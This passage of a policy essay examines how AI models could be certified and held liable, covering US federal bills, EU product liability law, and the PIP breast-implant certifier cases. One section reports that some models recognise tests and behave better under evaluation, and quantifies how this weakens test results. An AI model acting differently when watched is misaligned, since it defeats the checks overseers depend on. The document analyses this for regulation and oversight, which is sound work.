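| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
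| Before release | Approval required | Model must meet government standards | No binding federal safety standards |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would come closest to what the FDA does with high-risk medical devices, because a developer could not release an advanced model without permission. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors working inside AI companies.

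The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before the company used them internally as well as before release, because a model can cause harm inside the company that built it. Its sponsors, who include one Republican, outlined it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills but note that most of it would take 18 months to come into force. Developers will probably have replaced their current models several times by then.

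The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bears Obernolte's name, but he has not formally joined Trahan's revision. Trahan's office explains in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) that developers would have to publish a report on the capabilities, intended uses and risks of each new or substantially modified model, though they could remove trade secrets. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day.

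The July bill also split the checking between two kinds of private body. A licensed verifier would judge whether a company's safety framework is good enough if followed, and an auditor would certify that the company follows it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. Only the very largest developers would need a verifier, roughly five companies according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

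On this description, both checks mostly concern the company's procedures, like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. But *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, another supporter's article in the Washington Examiner, calls the verifier's work "an independent crash test of the products themselves", with CAISI deciding how much risk is acceptable. A verifier could both audit procedures and test products, since it is hard to judge a framework without testing a model built under it. Congress would still need to settle which of these the licence requires.

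The bill has critics on both sides. In *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, also from the Washington Examiner, the industry group NetChoice warns that the audits could expose trade secrets. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of safety and consumer groups asks the government to set binding standards and makes independent audits a minimum demand. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticizes the July version for neglecting the agency that would run the scheme.

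That last complaint may matter most in practice. An approval rule works only as well as the staff who carry it out, as the FDA's loss of AI reviewers suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same point about a federal plan from OpenAI, arguing that a requirement to pass CAISI's review would be binding only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with every release.

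### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Some proposals encourage companies to accept voluntary checks by offering protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that stalled in the state senate, would have let private bodies designated by the state certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. According to a supporter of FRONTIER in the Washington Examiner, states are now building voluntary markets for verification to address problems such as unreliable business software and chatbots that might push a teenager towards self-harm.

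There is a decent case for the exchange. Courts have not settled what reasonable care means for an AI developer, so a company that tests thoroughly cannot know whether a jury will think it did enough. With a certificate, it would know in advance. Verifiers could also change their tests faster than legislators can change a law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this model, argues in comments published by Capitol Releases for competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

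Competition can also make the checks worse. If developers choose and pay their verifier, they have an incentive to pick a lenient one, and a verifier that fails a customer's system may lose the customer. Boeing's employees felt similar pressure when they checked aircraft designs for the FAA. Licensing helps only if the government notices and removes lenient verifiers, which requires much of the expertise that private verification was supposed to let it do without. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing.

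The other objection is that testing cannot rule out rare failures. Suppose a verifier sends a model 10,000 requests for help with dangerous chemistry and gets no harmful answers. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03%. If users make a million such requests a year, up to 300 harmful answers would be consistent with the certificate. Someone harmed by one of those answers would still face a legal defence based on the test.

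Supporters can rightly reply that negligence law requires reasonable care, not a perfect product. That supports treating a certificate as evidence of care that a victim can rebut, but it does not support immunity. The protection should also lapse if the developer hid information from the verifier or changed the model after certification. On those terms, the exchange seems reasonable for a customer-service chatbot, whose common errors a verifier can measure. It is much harder to defend for rare catastrophes, because testing provides the least evidence about them and victims would suffer the greatest losses.

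### A product without a fixed purpose

IDx-DR detects one disease in images from one camera, whereas the same language model might draft a contract, suggest a dose of medicine and run commands on a company's computers. Because users decide how to use the model, an assessor cannot match the test to the conditions of use. Dividing the model's work into 50 kinds of task in 20 languages would give 1,000 combinations. Showing that the failure rate was below 1% in each would take 299 answers without a failure per combination, or 299,000 in all.

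A model that works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser, is even harder to certify. Its unacceptable outputs can be actions, and the harm they cause depends on what the tools can access. The practical response is to assess particular products, such as a chatbot that only handles refunds, and to limit what they can do. This does not certify the underlying model for general use.

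Providers also change their models often, and they can alter a model's behaviour without retraining it by rewriting its standing instructions or replacing a filter. China's standard requires a new in-house assessment after "important" updates but lets the provider decide which updates count. The Georgetown researchers who published the English translation doubt whether the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they revise their models. Even a quick re-test has limited value for models whose weights anyone can download, because a user can train the safeguards out of a copy and the developer cannot recall it.

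### What assessors are allowed to see

An outside assessor may have only the same access as a paying customer, who types a question and reads the answer. With more access, the assessor can test a version without safeguards, read the model's written reasoning, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities or examine its internal calculations. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that question-and-answer access is not enough for a rigorous audit. For example, a refusal might mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or only that the question's wording triggered a filter.

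Even well-placed assessors depend on the developer's goodwill. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had access to GPT-5's full reasoning before OpenAI released the model in 2025. In return for this and other confidential information, OpenAI required that its legal and communications staff approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed the condition, and the arrangement was better than testing without the information, but a regulator would not accept a certificate whose wording the manufacturer had to approve.

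Developers have reason to be cautious, because weights are valuable and easy to copy, and a full account of how to get around a model's safeguards would help criminals. Evaluators working on the company's premises, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, could see more without taking anything off site. But they could become too close to the people they assess, and the law would have to guarantee their right to publish their findings or at least report them to the regulator.

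### Models that recognise a test

Several system cards from 2026, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe models that show signs of knowing they are in a test. This matters if the model then behaves better than it would with real users. The effect on the arithmetic can be large. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test questions and always behaves well on those, but fails at rate f on the rest. The test then measures (1 − r) × f, and a clean result on n questions gives

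f ≤ 3 / [n × (1 − r)]

With 1,000 questions and no recognition, the limit is 0.3%. If the model recognises 80% of the questions, the limit rises to 1.5%, and if it recognises all of them, the test sets no limit. The assessor does not usually know r, the share of questions the model recognises. The model's written reasoning can include signs that it suspects a test, but it can also suspect one without any sign appearing there.

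A model may remark that a scenario looks artificial and still act as it would have otherwise, so recognising a test does not by itself mean deception. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to alter it and see whether the behaviour changes. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising artificial situations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour became somewhat more common in some tests. This experiment requires access to the model's internals, so an assessor limited to questions and answers cannot correct for the effect of recognition on test results.

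Realistic tests, such as ones built from real conversations with the users' permission, give an assessor better evidence than a longer list of obviously artificial questions. So does monitoring after release, when most of the model's inputs are real.

### Who is responsible after a model passes

In China, a provider remains responsible for prohibited answers after registration. The 2023 rules treat the provider as the producer of the content its service generates, and CAC can order corrections or suspend the service. A user who sues over a false answer has a harder task. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim over a chatbot's wrong information about a university because it regarded the chatbot as a service and the user had not shown that the company was at fault.

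In the EU, the provider of the general-purpose model answers to the Commission, which has been able to impose fines as large as those for high-risk systems since August 2026. A company that builds a hiring tool on the model is the provider of that tool and must assess it as a high-risk system. The company cannot rely on the model maker's signature on the code of practice, because nobody tested the model for hiring under that code.

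In the United States, injured people currently have to sue under state law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product-liability claims against Character.AI over a chatbot that she blamed for her son's suicide. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company was liable. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws. A developer would therefore have trouble using federal approval to block such claims, although makers of high-risk medical devices can do so.

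The SAFE AI Act draft goes further by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into another company's network while doing a permitted task, that company could seek compensation from the developer even if government evaluators had tested the model. It would probably get nothing from the government, because the exemption that protects the FAA's discretionary decisions would also cover most of the evaluators' judgements. A private verifier under the MONITOR or FRONTIER Act would not have this immunity unless Congress granted it.

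## Breast implants and the new EU liability rules: who pays after approval

The best-known rulings on whether a private certifier must compensate injured people concern breast implants. They matter for AI because the EU's AI Act uses the same kind of assessor, called a notified body, for some biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices. The FAA is largely immune from claims over its certification decisions, but a notified body is usually a private company that patients can at least try to sue.

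In March 2010 the French authorities found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold silicone breast implants, had filled them with industrial silicone not approved for the human body. About 300,000 women had received such implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). In January 2012 Germany's medical devices agency recommended removing them as a precaution. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

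### What the certifier inspected

Silicone implants have been in the EU's highest risk class for medical devices since 2003, so PIP needed a notified body before it could attach the CE mark. It hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, which held that role from 1997 to 2010. TÜV assessed PIP's quality system and examined the design documents, which specified an approved silicone.

Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV visited PIP's premises eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. According to a 2020 judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court (*Urteil VII ZR 151/18*), PIP switched to the approved silicone before each inspection and hid all signs of the unapproved silicone, so the visits did not reveal that PIP departed from the certified quality system at other times.

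The purchase records might have exposed this. A company that sells 100,000 implants in a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of silicone. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes of the approved kind, an auditor should ask where the rest came from.

PIP filed for insolvency in 2011, which made any claim against it nearly worthless. PIP's insurance policy with Allianz covered only harm in France. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice found that this limit did not amount to discrimination by nationality, as Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*. Women in other countries had to seek compensation from other parties. In Germany, public health insurers paid for some of the operations to remove the implants, and one of them sued TÜV for €50,287, the cost of treating 26 women.

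### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt had PIP implants fitted in Germany in December 2008 and removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have uncovered the fraud by checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required of a notified body. The Court answered in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), in case C-219/15.

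The Court held that the medical device directive of the time allowed a notified body to make unannounced visits, test devices and examine business records, but imposed no general duty to do so. The body still had to act with due diligence. If evidence indicated that a device might not comply with the rules, the body had to take every step necessary to meet its obligations, including deciding whether the certificate could remain valid.

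The Court also found that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, but that this did not mean patients could claim compensation from them, because the directive did not mention such claims. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but the Court did not think this created a right to sue. It left the conditions for liability to national law, which must treat these claims no worse than similar domestic ones and must not make them practically impossible. The Court did not decide whether TÜV was responsible, although DW reported that it had found TÜV not responsible.

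A certifier that examines very little will see few warning signs, which weakens a duty to react to them. Requiring due diligence limits this problem, but a court must then decide, years later, how alert the certifier should have been.

### German and French outcomes

The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017 because the lower court had found no breach of duty by TÜV. The ruling left open whether a notified body could ever be liable to patients in Germany, a question the same court answered in February 2020 in the health insurer's case.

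The court rejected the argument that TÜV's contract with PIP also protected patients. PIP had hired TÜV to gain access to the market. Patients could not see TÜV's work, and the court did not consider the CE mark a special seal of quality that justified extra trust.

But the court accepted that a patient could have a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs. In German law, someone who culpably breaks a rule designed to protect others must compensate them for the harm this causes, and the court held that the rules on notified bodies are of this kind. It also argued that if the manufacturer could sue a certifier for being too strict but patients could never sue it for being too lax, the certifier would have a reason to be lax.

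The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back to a court in Nuremberg to examine the facts, so its ruling did not establish that TÜV was liable. The insurer alleged that TÜV had failed to follow up irregularities at PIP dating back to 1996, and further problems in 2001 and from 2004 to 2007. TÜV disputed this.

French courts were more willing to hold TÜV responsible. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon found it liable to victims whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent, and further appeals followed.

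The difference is partly legal. French law generally requires anyone whose fault harms another person to compensate them, while a German claimant must show harm to a protected right or a breach of a protective rule. Since the 2020 ruling, German patients have also had a legal basis for a claim, but they still have to prove that the certifier broke its duties and that this caused their harm.

### What certifiers have to check now

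*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which has applied since May 2021, replaced the medical device directive and made several optional checks mandatory. A notified body must audit a manufacturer at least once a year. At least once every five years, it must arrive unannounced and test a sample of the products. For the riskiest devices, it must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of essential materials match the number of finished devices, which might have caught PIP. Manufacturers must also have enough financial cover for possible claims, in proportion to their size and the risk of the device.

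The AI Act is closer to the old directive. Notified bodies must audit the provider's quality system periodically, but the Act sets no minimum frequency for surprise visits. It requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance but gives injured people no claim against them, so the reasoning in Schmitt would probably apply again.

For software, the equivalent of checking the silicone is comparing the version customers run with the version the assessor examined. This takes little effort, because identical copies of a program produce identical digital fingerprints. A provider that retrains its AI model every month would have to keep a record of each version, and the assessor would have to examine that record.

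### Software as a product

Most injured people will claim against the manufacturer, and the EU has rewritten the rules for those claims. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May the EU corrected that date from 9 December, which had left a one-day gap between the new directive and the old one from 1985.

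Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, treat an AI provider as a manufacturer in the pre-adoption text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

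According to the recitals, "information" is not a product, so a publisher is not liable under these rules for a dangerous recipe in an e-book. A company whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice might argue that the advice was also information. The injured person could reply that the software produced the advice and was itself defective. Courts will have to decide whether such advice counts as information or as evidence of a defect in the software.

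The manufacturer remains responsible after the sale for as long as it can supply updates. It can be liable for a faulty update, for a missing update needed for safety, or for what a system learns in use.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The directive does not make notified bodies liable, and claims against them remain a matter of national law.

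### Disclosure and presumptions

A patient or pedestrian rarely has the test results and logs needed to prove that software was defective. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who can attend a hearing.

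In some situations the court must also presume part of the case.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
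| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever is likely, or both |

The company can rebut each presumption. The last one will probably matter most for AI. The recitals list machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is too difficult. The claimant still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, so a bad outcome after using an AI system is not enough.

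### Why a certificate is not a shield

Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent the damage. If the product complies with every rule, the court takes that into account but does not presume that the product was safe. For example, a defendant whose high-risk system lacks the logs that the AI Act requires starts at a disadvantage in court, but good logs may also give the court better evidence that a system was defective.

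A company has a defence if compliance with a legal requirement caused the defect. Suppose a law required a medical device to display only one diagnosis at a time, and a patient was harmed because the device hid the second. The manufacturer could use this defence, but it would struggle to do so if the requirement came from a harmonised standard, because following the standard was voluntary. The presumption of conformity under the AI Act concerns the Act's own requirements, so it does not establish that the product was as safe as people could expect.

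A company has a further defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Its own ignorance of the defect is not enough. A large enough test would usually reveal that a model performs badly for one group of patients, even if nobody can explain why. The defence is more plausible for a failure so rare or new that no known test would have found it.

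This is a sensible way to treat certification. A certificate records what an assessor examined at one time, and the victim had no say in the choice of test. The manufacturer can use thorough testing as evidence that its product was safe, but it is still liable if the product was defective, however good the testing was. Some developers will find this unfair. The argument for strict liability is that the company profits from the product and can insure against the remaining risk more easily than the injured person can.

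### Which countries are ready?

EU states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve states had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no public progress. Of the twelve with drafts, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along and expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

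The delay matters because a person generally cannot use a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that fails, the claimant may have to seek compensation from the state for the delay, in a second and probably slower case.

The new laws will also differ between countries. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Finland's draft has no defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and several others keep it. Denmark's draft lets a court order a company to compile new documents from information it holds, but Finland's only lets a court order the company to present existing evidence more clearly. That difference could decide the case for a claimant who needs error rates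 broken down by age or scanner.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. According to the recitals, financial loss on its own, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability under these rules. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand can therefore be liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

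Victims may also go uncompensated if the manufacturer is insolvent. The directive allows states to set up compensation funds for such victims but does not require it, nor does it require manufacturers to buy insurance. A start-up could sell a dangerous AI product and go bankrupt before its victims reached court, much as PIP did.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have filled part of the first gap. It covered fault-based claims under national law, which can include claims for discrimination and, in some countries, financial loss. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In certain cases they would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The proposal would not have created a new right to compensation, so claimants would still have needed a national law that covered their loss.

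The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, the Socialist member Alex Agius Saliba called this "a big mistake", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. She is right that the Act imposes many duties, but it does not give an injured person a claim for damages, so the two laws have different purposes.

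The debate now also covers harm that occurs before a product goes on sale. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links renewed calls for liability rules to recent incidents involving AI agents, some of which happened during testing. A manufacturer has a defence under the revised directive if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so people harmed in an internal test may have to rely on national fault rules.

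### A certified tool misses a cancer

Suppose a company starts selling breast-screening software in the EU in 2027, after a notified body has certified it. The company declares a sensitivity of 90%, so the software is expected to miss one cancer in ten. In 2028 the software clears a woman's scan. Fourteen months later, doctors find an advanced cancer that was already visible on the earlier image.

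The patient can claim for personal injury, but only for the harm that earlier treatment would have prevented. The missed cancer does not by itself establish a defect, because even a tool that works as declared misses some. She therefore asks the court to order the company to disclose its test results. In those results, the tool found 42 of 60 cancers (70%) on scans from her hospital's model of scanner. The 95% interval runs from roughly 57% to 81%, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap. The gap, which the instructions did not mention, is strong evidence of a defect.

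She also has to connect the defect to her own case. The tool misses 30% of cancers on this scanner but would miss 10% if it worked as declared. If a tool that met the declared figure would also have found every cancer this one found, the share of misses due to the defect is

(30% − 10%) / 30% = 67%

The defect therefore likely caused her missed diagnosis. That might not satisfy a court that normally demands near certainty, but it should be enough if the court accepts that proof is excessively difficult. The company's experts could answer that at the top of the interval, a sensitivity of 81%, the share of missed cancers attributable to the defect falls to about 47%. If the tool had found 85% of cancers on this scanner, the share would be only 33%, and she would probably lose on this point.

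The company can show the court its certificate, but that does not excuse the results for this scanner. The defence for undiscoverable defects would fail because the company's own tests had revealed the problem. The company also could not argue that approval bars the claim, as American makers of high-risk devices often can. If a radiologist also overlooked the tumour, the company would still owe the patient full compensation and could then try to recover a share from the hospital.

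If the company has gone bankrupt, the notified body is the obvious party to sue. In Germany the patient would rely on the reasoning of the 2020 ruling and have to prove that the notified body broke its duties. A notified body that had the scanner results in its file and ignored them would struggle to defend itself. If the company had hidden the results and nothing else looked suspicious, the claim would probably fail.

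### A self-assessed model refuses a loan

Suppose a bank uses a credit model whose provider assessed it under the AI Act's internal procedure. The model wrongly classifies a reliable borrower as high-risk, and the bank refuses her a €20,000 loan at 6% interest. She borrows the money elsewhere at 11% and pays about €2,900 more over five years.

The revised Product Liability Directive gives her no claim, even if the model was clearly at fault, because her loss is purely financial. The same would be true if the model had refused her because of her sex or ethnicity. She might have a claim if the refusal had caused a recognised psychiatric illness, but she would have to show that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that test is hard to apply to a credit score.

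She has other routes. EU law bans discrimination by race or sex in services such as credit, and if she presents facts that suggest it, the company must prove that it did not discriminate. She could also claim under data protection law if a breach of that law, such as the use of inaccurate data about her, caused the loss. If the model merely performed poorly, she needs a claim under national law. A French court could consider whether the provider was at fault. A German court would first have to decide whether the AI Act's requirements are meant to protect borrowers' money. That aim is less obvious than the aim of protecting patients in the rules on implants.

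No notified body examined the model, so the borrower has no certifier to sue, and a fine on the provider would not compensate her. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive could have helped her obtain the model's test results and link the provider's fault to the refusal. It would not have guaranteed her the €2,900, and few people suing alone would pay for an expert witness to recover that sum.
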